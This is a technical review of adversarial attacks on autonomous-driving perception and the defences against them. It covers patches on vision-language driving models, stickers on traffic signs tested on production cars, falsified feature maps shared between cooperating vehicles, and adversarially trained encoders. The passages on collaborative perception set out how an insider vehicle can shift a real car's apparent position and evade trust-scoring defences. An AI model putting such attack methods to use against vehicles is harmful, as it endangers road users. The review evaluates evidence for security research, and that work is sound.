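A car's camera takes many pictures of an object as the car approaches, so a patch has to keep working until it is too late to brake or steer away. *RACF* (2026), which tests patches that interfere with a small autonomous car's braking, therefore compares how long the attack lasts with how quickly the system reacts. It counts late braking as a failure.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) measured persistence in CARLA with three vision-language models: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one scene, the car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car drove along a motorway at 85 km/h, and a patch on a billboard was meant to make the model recommend turning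 right, into a concrete barrier. The attacker could query a model about 6,000 times for each patch but didn't have the model's weights.

At the crossing, patches caused the unsafe recommendation 72 to 84% of the time on the model they were designed for and 58 to 72% of the time on the other two. The motorway results were slightly higher. A separate frame-by-frame analysis at the crossing found that transferred patches affected 64.7 to 79.4% of frames. Fernandez and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the models' vulnerability to the vision encoder. The two models they group as having CLIP-based encoders were also more vulnerable to each other's patches, which fits the pattern in attacks on general-purpose models.

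These figures overstate the effect of the pattern. They include the unsafe recommendations that the models make without a patch. The control runs also had no patch, so they can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of any bright poster. When optimising the patches, the simulation varied the brightness by only 10% in either direction, far less than the difference between noon and dusk.

Whether an error in 72% of frames is dangerous depends on how the car combines the frames. Suppose the car examines eight frames and the attack has an independent 72% chance of succeeding in each. If the car follows the majority, the attack succeeds about 84% of the time. If the car brakes whenever any frame calls for braking, the attack must succeed in all eight, which happens about 7% of the time. Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, so the real figures would be closer together, but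 the rule would still matter. Braking after a single warning makes the car harder to fool in this way but also causes more unnecessary braking.

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) presents a digital attack that directly targets the consistency between video frames. The attack first alters important objects in selected frames by up to 32 grey levels. It then changes moving regions by up to 16 levels to make neighbouring frames look less alike to a substitute video encoder. The evaluation used 800 driving videos from the BDD100K dataset and 85 scenes from the nuScenes dataset.

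| Model | BDD100K, first stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, first stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

The second stage helped a great deal against the two general-purpose models, but not against Dolphins on BDD100K. Bin Jahlan and colleagues attribute the gains to disrupting consistency over time. But the second stage also adds more perturbation, and on BDD100K the average SSIM similarity to the original fell from 0.93 to 0.82. A fair control would add the same amount of perturbation without targeting the links between frames.

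The success measure is also weak. It counts an attack as successful if the model's descriptions before and after the attack share fewer than half of their distinct words. Like BLEU, it can miss a dangerous one-word change, and it can count a harmless paraphrase as a successful attack. The study did not test the attacks with the models driving.

### Traffic signs on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful test on a commercial system. It reports that altered speed-limit signs, made without access to the system's weights, consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. The test covered only one car, so it could not show how common the weakness was.

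In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They recreated three published attacks that use visible stickers to hide a sign from the car, and computed the stickers for each attack on two open detectors. Each car recognised stop signs, 25 mph speed-limit signs or both, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The researchers repeated each combination three times.

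The stickers succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the rest, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. One of the successful attacks had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, so a commercial system can be more vulnerable than a research model. The attack with the best published record, which had fooled an unnamed commercial car, failed on all four cars.

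One possible reason is that some cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove on. Three of the four cars still registered the sign when they passed the place where it had been. An attacker hiding a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker creating a false sign needs to succeed only once. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides it 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall 35% of the time, while one that creates a false sign 10% of the time at each chance succeeds 65% of the time. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some white-box hiding attacks fell from about 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less.

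Memory alone can't explain the road-test results, because the car without memory resisted every attack, while the car that the stickers fooled had memory. Differences between the cars' recognition models must account for part of the results.

The slow test speed also favoured the cars. They drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave them about 22 seconds to detect the sign over the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. However, all the tests took place on sunny afternoons, which suited the stickers. The researchers judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so the results don't show how an automated car would have driven.

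### From a wrong scene to a wrong manoeuvre

Many studies give a model recorded images and score its answers. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and each decision affects what it sees next. This feedback can correct an error, because the car gets a better view as it approaches, or make it worse, because a car that has drifted out of its lane sees an unfamiliar scene.

The main sceptical study is *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). It tested three object-hiding attacks on four detectors, each within a complete driving system that included tracking, planning and control. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports that, in this study, attacks that made the detector miss an object more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the driving. That makes sense if the remaining detections come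 early enough for the car to stop, or if a tracker keeps the object in memory between them. But the 2023 study also designed a new attack around the whole system to overcome this, so its criticism applies to particular attacks and how researchers measured them.

The ADvLM experiments show a similar gap between attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran LMDrive on short routes in CARLA, five times for each attack. A lower infraction score means more or worse violations, while higher numbers in the other columns mean more incidents.

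| Attack | Infraction score | Hitting vehicles | Hitting fixed objects | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.787 | 0.832 | 1.989 | 1.437 |
| AttackVLM | 0.775 | 0.810 | 1.950 | 1.450 |
| AnyAttack | 0.780 | 0.820 | 1.980 | 1.420 |
| FGSM | 0.721 | 0.663 | 4.494 | 4.577 |
| PGD | 0.608 | 1.454 | 5.704 | 5.203 |
| ADvLM | 0.599 | 2.954 | 6.869 | 5.188 |

AttackVLM and AnyAttack, two general attacks designed to work without the model's weights, hardly changed the driving, while the attacks that used the weights changed it a lot. PGD did almost as much overall damage as ADvLM, but ADvLM caused about twice as many collisions with other vehicles. ADvLM only partly adapts to different wordings of the driving instruction. With recorded images, it lowered DriveLM's score by 17.0 points for a single wording, but by an average of only 6.6 points across five wordings with the same meaning.

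CAD also changed the driving without access to the model's weights, but its effect was smaller. The researchers attacked LMDrive's camera images every 50 frames and averaged the results of three runs. CAD lowered the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, by 19%, from 49.3 to 40.0 out of 100. The other attacks tested lowered it by 7% on average. Even without an attack, LMDrive completed only 59% of its route, so it is a poor guide to how a car fit for public roads would respond.

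More recent models are also vulnerable. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that closed-loop attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of cases against the driving model Alpamayo1 and in 48% against its successor, Alpamayo1.5. Successful attacks typically led to new safety violations.

ADvLM has also changed the course of a real vehicle. In ten daytime runs, an experimental vehicle controlled by Dolphins left its route seven times with the attack and never without it. The test supports the claim that a planner will act on a misread scene. But the researchers added the perturbation directly to the model's input, so the test doesn't show that an outsider could introduce it through the camera.

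### Other sensors, warnings and the driver

Many automated cars also have radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A patch that hides a lorry from the camera doesn't stop the lorry from reflecting those pulses. But *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, points out that Tesla deliberately leaves out both. It also argues that combining sensors can amplify an error instead of correcting it.

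In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked Transfuser and Interfuser, two end-to-end driving models that combine cameras with other sensors. They attacked only the cameras, in three ways: blur like that caused when sound waves disturb an image stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and digital perturbations, capped at 4 and 8 levels, that make false objects appear. None of the attacks required the driving models' weights. The driving score fell by up to 99%, even though the other sensors worked normally.

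This is strong evidence that adding a sensor does not automatically make a car safer. A network trained on all the sensors together may never learn to rely on the lidar when the camera image is damaged. A separate emergency-braking system that used only the lidar might still have stopped the car.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty of 0.6 for each vehicle hit and 0.7 for each red light run. A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 42. A car that stops safely after 11 metres of the 1,130-metre test route and never moves again scores 1, so a 99% fall in the score doesn't mean a 99% chance of a crash. Sahu and colleagues also used only one route.

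They report that intermittent attacks were enough to cause catastrophic failures. They blurred every frame, every fourth frame, or every eleventh frame, which is once every 0.55 seconds at 20 frames per second. This suggests that a few clean frames won't always let the car recover. Because the attacks were repeated, the results don't show that a single blurred frame can cause a failure.

Software can also look for signs of an attack. Sahu and colleagues' detector checks whether overlapping cameras and successive frames agree. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is designed to distinguish visible patches from noise spread over the whole picture, then cover the patch or adjust the instructions to the driving model. The average improvement was 3.83% for patches and 1.06% for noise, so this defence leaves most of the problem unsolved.

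The experimental vehicle in the ADvLM test had some built-in protection, but it usually reacted too slowly or not at all. The vehicle gave a warning and braked within half a second in only two of the seven runs in which it left its route.

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is the last safeguard, but a robotaxi has no driver. Drivers are a better safeguard against a missed stop sign than against a sudden swerve, because they can see the sign well in advance, even under a few stickers, and brake. The ADvLM paper gives an average human reaction time of 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-keeping systems leave their lane before a driver could react.

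### Malicious attacks on public roads

Researchers staged all of these attacks in simulators, on test tracks or with cars they controlled. None of the studies documents a malicious attack on a public road or establishes whether one has ever happened.

An evasion attack on a camera-based driving model would be hard to prove. Investigators could photograph a suspicious sticker, but they would also have to show that its pattern caused the error, rather than glare, dirt or an ordinary mistake by the model. This would require the recorded camera frames and the exact version of the model. A digital perturbation would leave nothing at the roadside, and a car that stored only its decisions would have no record of it. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

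An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can more easily cover it or take it down, which works on every make of car and on human drivers too. An adversarial patch mainly suits an attacker who wants to mislead automated cars while the sign still looks normal enough that nobody replaces it.

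## Vehicles that share encoded sensor data

An attacker can also mislead a car without going near its cameras, by sending it false sensor data from another vehicle. In collaborative perception, the car is designed to accept data from other vehicles and use it to perceive the road, so a participant can easily meet the first condition for a real danger, which is getting the perturbation to the model.

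*Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), describes three stages at which vehicles can share what they sense. In early fusion, vehicles send raw data, such as laser scans, which the receiver combines before running any neural network. This takes the most bandwidth. In late fusion, each vehicle runs its own detector and sends only a list of boxes around the objects it detects, and the receiver merges the boxes that overlap. The lists are short, but they carry over every vehicle's missed and false detections.

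Intermediate fusion, in which vehicles share encoded feature maps, comes between the two. If V is the receiver's own scan, A the attacker's and X an honest vehicle's, the receiver normally computes g(f(V), f(A), f(X)). Under attack it computes

g(f(V), f(A) + d, f(X)).

The receiver is then running the second half of a network whose first half ran in a stranger's car.

### Why authentication does not help

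A digital signature proves which participant sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message accurately describes the road. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, assume an attacker who controls a participating vehicle with a valid identity. This attacker changes the feature map before the vehicle signs it, so the signature is still valid. Special hardware could certify that the vehicle ran the correct software, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider the added delay unsuitable for real-time driving.

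The insider also has a copy of the model's weights, because vehicles that share feature maps usually run the same network. White-box access is therefore a more natural assumption here than in most attacks on cameras or radio signals.

The insider could replace the whole code, as an attacker inside a radio transmitter could. But the receiver can compare the code with its own sensor data and other vehicles' messages, so the attacker has good reason to keep the change small.

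### From general damage to chosen objects

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, introduced untargeted attacks on shared feature maps. They changed each number in one vehicle's map by up to 0.1 and measured the effect on average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. A detected box counted as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was above 0.7. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

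With two vehicles, one of them the attacker, precision fell from 82 to 8 out of 100. It fell from 90 to 52 with four vehicles and from 93 to 76 with six, because the other vehicles' maps diluted the false one. Random noise of the same size had no effect, so the attack meets the noise condition. Adversarial training against one attacker brought precision with four vehicles back to 90, but precision was only 75 when three of the four attacked together.

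The attack was much weaker when the attacker lacked the model's weights. With two vehicles, a perturbation computed on a separately trained substitute lowered precision by less than one point, because two networks can store the same information in different channels. When Tu and colleagues let the attacker intercept real messages and train the substitute to produce similar ones, precision fell by about ten points.

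Untargeted attacks can also be easy to notice. In tests reported in *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), PGD raised false detections from about 1 per frame to 30. Later attacks insert or remove one chosen object. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack from 2024 by decoding the attacker's map on its own. The attack had removed the chosen vehicle in every case and inserted a false one in 81%.

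The receiver can easily catch a missing or invented car nearby by checking its own sensor data. Pretend Benign, a 2025 attack, therefore concentrates on areas where the receiver's sensors have a poor view. Zhang, Zhang and Mao object that these areas tend to be far away. In their example, the nearest false detection was more than 20 metres from the receiver, where it would rarely affect driving.

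### Moving a real car by half a metre

Zhang, Zhang and Mao's own attack shifts the perceived position of a real car near the receiver without changing the number of objects. The receiver may well see that car with its own sensors. A "move-in" attack makes a car in the next lane appear closer to the receiver's lane, so that the receiver brakes unnecessarily. A "move-out" attack makes a real obstacle appear to be out of the way, so that the receiver brakes too late.

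The attacker can't simply delete the car and insert a copy beside it. The old and new boxes overlap, and the two changes work against each other in the overlap. Zhang, Zhang and Mao use this procedure instead:

1. The attacker's software simulates laser scans of a car at the false position, seen from four points around it.
2. It runs the simulated scans through the normal encoder and puts the resulting features into the attacker's own map.
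3. It multiplies these features by a factor of 1.2 to 3, depending on the model, because honest vehicles are reporting the car at its true position and would otherwise outweigh them.
4. A small trained network, with about 40,000 parameters, corrects the result for the local surroundings.

The perturbation is small in area but not in strength. No person looks at the map, so the attacker only has to evade automatic checks.

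The tests used single frames from OPV2V, a simulated dataset with two to seven cooperating vehicles per frame, and V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles and roadside sensors. The target box was 0.5 to 2 metres from the true position and rotated by up to 10 degrees. An attack counted as successful if the detected box had an IoU above 0.5 with the target box. On OPV2V, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases against the fusion model AttFusion, 93% against CoBEVT and 94% against V2VNet. On V2X-Real, it succeeded in 76% of cases against AttFusion.

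The success criterion is lenient for the smallest shifts. A box 1.8 metres wide that moves sideways by half a metre still has an IoU of 1.3/2.3 = 0.57 with its old position, so an attack that didn't move the box would count as a success. The comparison method, a single PGD step, left the average overlap on OPV2V almost unchanged and still met the criterion in 9 to 15% of cases. With a stricter IoU threshold of 0.7, the full attack succeeded in 34 to 57% of cases across both datasets.

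The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases even when the vehicles used different encoders and a system translated between them. It took about 36 milliseconds per frame, which is less than the 50 to 100 milliseconds between messages, but it ran on a server with a powerful graphics processor rather than on a car's computer.

### From a shifted box to a braking car

A single half-metre error does little. Errors across successive frames are more dangerous because the tracker uses successive positions to estimate each car's speed, and the predictor extends that movement into the future. Suppose the system runs at ten frames a second and the attacker shifts a neighbouring car's apparent position sideways by 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5 metres in three successive frames. The car then seems to drift at about 1.7 metres per second. A predictor that extends this drift for two seconds puts the car 3.3 metres to the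 side, nearly a full lane. A real tracker smooths the positions and would absorb part of the drift.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao plan such sequences automatically. In every frame the attacker observes the traffic, predicts how it will develop, and recalculates the remaining shifts, none of which may exceed 0.5 metres. On OPV2V they report an average deviation of up to 10 metres between the predicted and true paths, which is close to what the attacker planned. In their analysis of the distributions, however, the median deviation achieved is about 3 metres, because the attack on the feature map can't carry out the plan exactly.

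They also counted how often the predicted path came within 3 metres of the receiver, close enough to trigger emergency braking. This happened in 25 to 46% of the OPV2V scenarios when the attacker knew the receiver's predictor, and in 38 to 50% when the receiver used a different one. On the real traffic recorded in V2X-Real, it happened in only 7 to 11%. The abstract gives the rate as "up to 50%" and omits these lower figures.

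These tests replay fixed traffic, so the authors also ran the attack in CARLA with a receiver that reacted. The move-in attack caused unwarranted braking in 9 of 12 scenarios and slowed the car by 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed. The move-out attack raised the collision risk in 4 of 10 scenarios. In those four, the car braked late and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. Some runs ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h.

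The percentages are rough because there were so few runs. Treating the runs as random samples gives 95% confidence intervals of about 43 to 95% for braking and 12 to 74% for collision risk. The receiver and the attacker were also the only two vehicles sharing data, so there was no data from an honest third vehicle to contradict the attacker's. Still, the experiment shows that an error of half a metre can pass through tracking, prediction and control and change what a simulated car does.

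### Why a check on the whole map misses the shift

The encoder in these tests divides the surroundings into a grid of 704 × 200 cells, about 140,000 in all, each 0.4 metres wide. A car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 45 cells, which fits the reported figure of about 50 altered locations, less than 0.04% of the map.

LUCIA, a defence from 2025, adds up the differences between vehicles' maps over all cells and gives less weight to a vehicle whose map differs a lot. Honest maps also differ, because the vehicles see the street from different angles. Suppose the normal difference is 1 unit per cell, for a total of 140,000, and an attack raises it to 5 units in 50 cells. The average over those 50 cells rises fivefold, but the total rises only 0.14%, to 140,200, which is too little to stand out from the ordinary variation between frames. Zhang, Zhang and Mao put the affected region at about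 400 cells, which would still raise the total by only 1.1%. In their measurements, LUCIA's average trust score for the attacker fell from 0.509 to 0.494.

Comparing detected objects doesn't help much either. A defence called CAD flags detection boxes on ground that another vehicle's sensors show to be empty. An invented car covers about 7 square metres of empty ground, but a real car shifted sideways by half a metre covers only 2, and one shifted forwards covers 0.9. At a threshold that gives false alarms in 5% of clean cases, CAD caught 5 to 13% of the multi-frame attacks, little better than chance.

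### A detector for single objects

The paper's own defence, PoseGuard, checks the map one object at a time. It selects the objects whose predicted paths could affect the car's driving, then compares the fused detection of each with what the car's own sensors show. Where the two disagree, it extracts the cells around the object from every vehicle's map and measures how much they differ between vehicles.

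At a false-alarm rate of 5%, PoseGuard caught 58 to 84% of the multi-frame attacks on OPV2V and 49 to 53% on V2X-Real. It also raised an alarm in all 22 CARLA runs. But a 5% rate is high for a car. If the detector checked one object ten times a second and the errors were independent, it would give a false alarm every two seconds on average. Its first two steps should reduce the number of checks, but the single-frame tests used only the last step.

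PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification in step 3 of the attack. The table compares the full single-frame attack with a version that leaves out both the amplification and the correcting network.

| Model and data | Full attack: success | Full attack: detected | Simple attack: success | Simple attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 75.0% | 96.0% | 41.7% | 9.3% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 94.0% | 99.3% | 67.7% | 15.0% |
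| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 93.3% | 98.0% | 62.0% | 10.0% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 76.0% | 80.5% | 58.0% | 9.0% |

An attacker who knows about the detector would surely accept a success rate of 42 to 68% in return for going unnoticed about nine times out of ten, though Zhang, Zhang and Mao describe this as a trade-off in which an attacker who avoids detection can't shift the car reliably. On V2X-Real, amplification alone added only one percentage point to the success rate. Zhang, Zhang and Mao don't report whether the simple version can sustain a shift over several frames, which it would need to do to affect the driving.

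### When any vehicle may send false data

Most defences use the receiving car's own data as a trusted reference. ROBOSAC, for example, fuses data from random subsets of the vehicles until the result agrees with what the receiver detects alone. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated detection by training a classifier on the difference between the receiver's feature map and each incoming one. But an attacker can corrupt the receiver's own feature map, for instance by firing laser pulses at its lidar.

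In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore trust no vehicle and use the previous frame as the reference. In their tests, the similarity between successive sets of detections was normally around 0.8 and rarely above 0.3 under attack. When it drops below 0.35, the receiver splits the vehicles into two groups, fuses each group's data separately and checks both results against the previous frame. If k vehicles are malicious, a random group has about a 1/2ᵏ chance of containing none of them. So if a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two attackers, and the suspects are the vehicles that never appear in a passing group.

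The method needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. When two of the five vehicles were attackers using PGD perturbations, it raised average precision from 17 to 69 (at an IoU threshold of 0.5). Average precision was 81 without an attack and 56 for a car that ignored the other vehicles' data, so sharing data was still worthwhile under attack when the defence was used. Depending on the attack, the defence recovered 79 to 87% of the lost precision.

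The method would almost certainly miss a shifted car. If 20 objects are in view and one fails to match, the similarity is still 19/21 = 0.90. Yu and colleagues accept such misses because, they argue, an attack doesn't significantly affect perception if the detections stay similar, but the CARLA runs suggest that it can. The method also relies on the first frame being clean.

Several attackers can also make one another look trustworthy, because their maps resemble each other. LUCIA's precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.85 with one Pretend Benign attacker but 0.25 with two. A defence by He and colleagues combines three comparisons: over the whole map, over the regions where the receiver is uncertain, and between the overall layout of those regions and the receiver's own. With this defence, precision was 0.79 with two attackers and 0.67 with four. With four attackers and no defence, it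 was 0.09. The method still assumes that the receiver is trustworthy. The attackers also computed their perturbations independently, so a coordinated group might be more effective.

Liu, Wang and colleagues designed SABER to detect vehicles that falsify only a small share of their reports. If a car describes 20 objects and falsifies one, 95% of its reports are true, so a single trust score barely drops. SABER instead keeps a separate score for each combination of vehicle and object, and the lowest score limits the vehicle's overall trust. It also checks each vehicle's reports against evidence that doesn't include that vehicle's own reports. On OPV2V, SABER flagged 86 to 88% of attackers who used the 2024 method to remove or insert one object, and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of honest vehicles.

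SABER needs honest vehicles that can see the disputed object, and enough frames for evidence to build up. The main tests used attacks lasting ten frames, and according to the paper, an attack lasting one or two may end too soon to be detected. No test covered shifted positions. SABER treats two boxes as the same object if their IoU is at least 0.3, so it would probably accept a report that places a car half a metre from its true position.

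### What vehicles share today

The pose-shift attack requires a compromised participant, knowledge of the shared network and a suitable car near the receiver. It also assumes modular driving software, with separate tracking and prediction. Zhang, Zhang and Mao did not study end-to-end driving models. They used open research software, and commercial systems may have undisclosed defences.

The attack also assumes that cars exchange feature maps, which few if any seem to do outside research. In 2023 Liu, Gao and colleagues described late fusion, in which cars share detected objects, as the predominant approach in industry. SAE J3224 and ETSI's Collective Perception Message, the American and European message standards that Liu, Wang and colleagues cite, also provide for sharing detected objects. The "semantic features" in 3GPP's draft 6G use case are the size, position and velocity of objects,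 which are closer to an object list than a feature map.

Late fusion doesn't remove the danger. An insider who shares object lists can shift a car's reported position by half a metre by writing down a false one, without gradients, simulated scans or a neural network. The tracker and predictor would process that error in the same way.

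## What makes an encoder robust and what it costs

An encoder is robust at an input x if no perturbation within the budget moves the code far enough to change the meaning that the receiver decodes. Let m(x) be the distance from f(x) to the nearest code that the receiver decodes with a different meaning. The encoder is then robust at x if

‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ < m(x) for every d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε.

The encoder determines how far the code moves, but the distance it can safely move depends on the receiver. Training through channel noise, for example, may increase m(x) but doesn't stop the encoder from amplifying a change to the picture. The condition is stricter than necessary because a large move in the code doesn't always change the meaning.

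A constant encoder, which gives every picture the same code, meets this condition because no change to the picture can alter the receiver's output. It is also useless, because the receiver outputs the same thing for a stop sign and a cow. The definition must therefore also require the receiver to decode the clean input correctly. The collapsed sentence classifiers in Slim and colleagues' tests failed this requirement, although attacks hardly changed their answers. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a system gets right even under attack, covers both requirements. With ten equally common classes, a constant encoder scores 10%.

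Some inputs look alike but mean different things. Suppose two photographs of a distant, faded sign differ only in that one shows a speed limit of 30 and the other 80, and no pixel differs by more than 16 grey levels. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can turn either photograph into the average of the two. An encoder that was robust at both photographs would have to encode this average so that the receiver decodes it as both 30 and 80, which is impossible.

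A fixed cap on perturbation size can allow changes that alter how a person reads an image. For example, two photographs may show signs with different numbers, while the average of the two images is within the cap for both. Nobody could read the average as both numbers, so for at least one photograph the perturbation changes the number a person would read. Training an encoder to withstand every perturbation within the cap pushes it to represent the two signs the same way.

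### Adversarial training of the encoder

A developer can make an encoder more robust without knowing which receivers will use its codes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this for CLIP's vision encoder with a method called FARE. They train a copy f′ of the original encoder f to

minimise Σ max ‖f′(x + d) − f(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the training pictures and the maximum over all perturbations within the budget. For each picture, ten steps of PGD search for the perturbation that takes the new encoder's code furthest from the original code. Training then adjusts f′ to bring the code back. Two passes through the ImageNet photographs took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

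Because the original code is a fixed target, a constant encoder would do badly on this objective, and a developer can put f′ into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language model. An older method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to give perturbed ImageNet pictures the right label, which can distort the codes of pictures outside the ImageNet classes.

The table compares the encoders at caps of 2 and 4 grey levels. The caption scores are CIDEr scores, multiplied by 100, for captions written by LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The accuracy figures are averages over 13 image datasets that the encoders classified without further training.

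| Encoder (training cap) | Captions: clean | Captions: 2 levels | Captions: 4 levels | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: 2 levels | Accuracy: 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (4) | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (2) | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE (4) | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

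Training FARE at the larger cap lowered average clean accuracy by 12 percentage points and raised accuracy under the stronger attack from zero to about a third. The effect on clean accuracy varied widely between tasks. It fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images but rose slightly on one set of everyday objects. LLaVA's score on a test of whether it can tell if an object is in a picture also fell, from 84.5 to 76.3.

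FARE did much better against attacks that aimed at one exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 steps per attack. LLaVA produced the sentence every time with the original encoder and never with FARE trained at 4 levels. Their conclusion that such stealthy attacks are no longer possible with their encoder is too strong, because zero successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and a caption that conveyed the attacker's meaning in other words would not have counted as a success.

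The protection also weakens against larger perturbations. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, tested LLaVA with a FARE encoder at a perturbation cap of 16 levels, at least four times the cap used in training. Three attacks steered its captions towards a target picture in 24 to 51% of cases, compared with 88 to 94% for the original encoder.

### Attackers who know about the defence

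In an adaptive attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the system with its defence in place. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA with the FARE encoder against perturbations of 4 levels. The caption score was 105.3 when they reused perturbations computed on LLaVA with the original encoder, but 40.9 when they attacked the FARE version directly. Testing only with the reused perturbations would have made the defence look almost perfect.

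This mistake has been common in research on classifiers. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry broke thirteen published defences with attacks designed for each, even though most of the original papers reported attempts at adaptive testing. Adversarial training is comparatively easy to test because the defence is in the weights, so an ordinary gradient attack on those weights already accounts for it. Defences that add random noise, rounding or extra processing are harder to test, because they can disrupt the gradients without removing the weakness.

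### Moving away from the original code

FARE's fixed target makes the new encoder easy to install but may limit how robust it can become. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, dropped the target. They trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to work with encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on huge collections of pictures and captions. Under strong white-box attacks, the resulting models beat those with FARE-type encoders by an average of 28 CIDEr points on captions and 11.7% on questions about pictures.

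The drawback is that a developer has to retrain the vision-language model. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) keeps to the less demanding approach of replacing LLaVA's encoder with a hardened CLIP encoder.

Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the whole vision-language model. This made the model worse on both clean and attacked pictures when it used an ordinary CLIP encoder, but added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% on question answering when it used a robust one. The language model apparently can't learn to compensate when an attacker can move the encoder's codes almost anywhere.

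To predict which robust encoders would suit a language model, researchers fitted a single linear map from each encoder's codes to CLIP's codes, then attacked the result. Encoders adversarially trained on captions kept much of CLIP's ability to recognise new classes, while those trained only on ImageNet labels did much worse. An encoder can therefore be robust for its original task but still lack distinctions that another receiver needs.

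### Robust text encoders

For text, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the same objective as FARE but replace the cap on pixel changes with a limit on edited characters. Their training method, LEAF, searches for a harmful edit in two steps. It first tries a space at 50 random positions in the sentence, one at a time, and keeps the position that changes the code most. It then tries 50 random characters at that position. The search takes about 3 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 118 seconds for a thorough version of Charmer, an earlier search method.

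Training raised accuracy on sorting news items by topic from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could edit one character. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured this with the thorough Charmer search, so the test was harder than the training. Training on purely random edits gained 9.9 points, about half of the total improvement, which suggests that the original encoder handled both ordinary typing errors and attacks poorly.

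Text also has real examples of inputs that look alike but mean different things, such as "cat" and "car". Training on unrestricted edits pushes the codes of such words together, and CLIP also uses these codes to classify pictures. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 74.7% to 65.5% after this training. When training excluded edits that create new English words, picture accuracy hardly fell and the text encoder still became more robust.

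### Discrete codebooks

A transmitter can also remove small changes to the code by rounding it. *Robust Semantic Communications with Masked VQ-VAE Enabled Codebook* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the transmitter and receiver share a codebook of 256 vectors. The encoder computes a vector for each patch of the picture, finds the nearest vector in the codebook and sends only its 8-bit index. The receiver uses the index to look up the codebook vector and works from that.

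Suppose two codebook entries are at 0 and 1 on a line, so the boundary between them is at 0.5. If an attacker moves a code from 0.1 to 0.4, the transmitter still sends the index of 0 and the attack has no effect. If the attacker moves a code from 0.45 to 0.55, the transmitter sends the index of 1, and the codebook has amplified a change of 0.1 into a change of 1 at the receiver. A picture has many patches, and an attacker can concentrate on those whose codes are already near a boundary.

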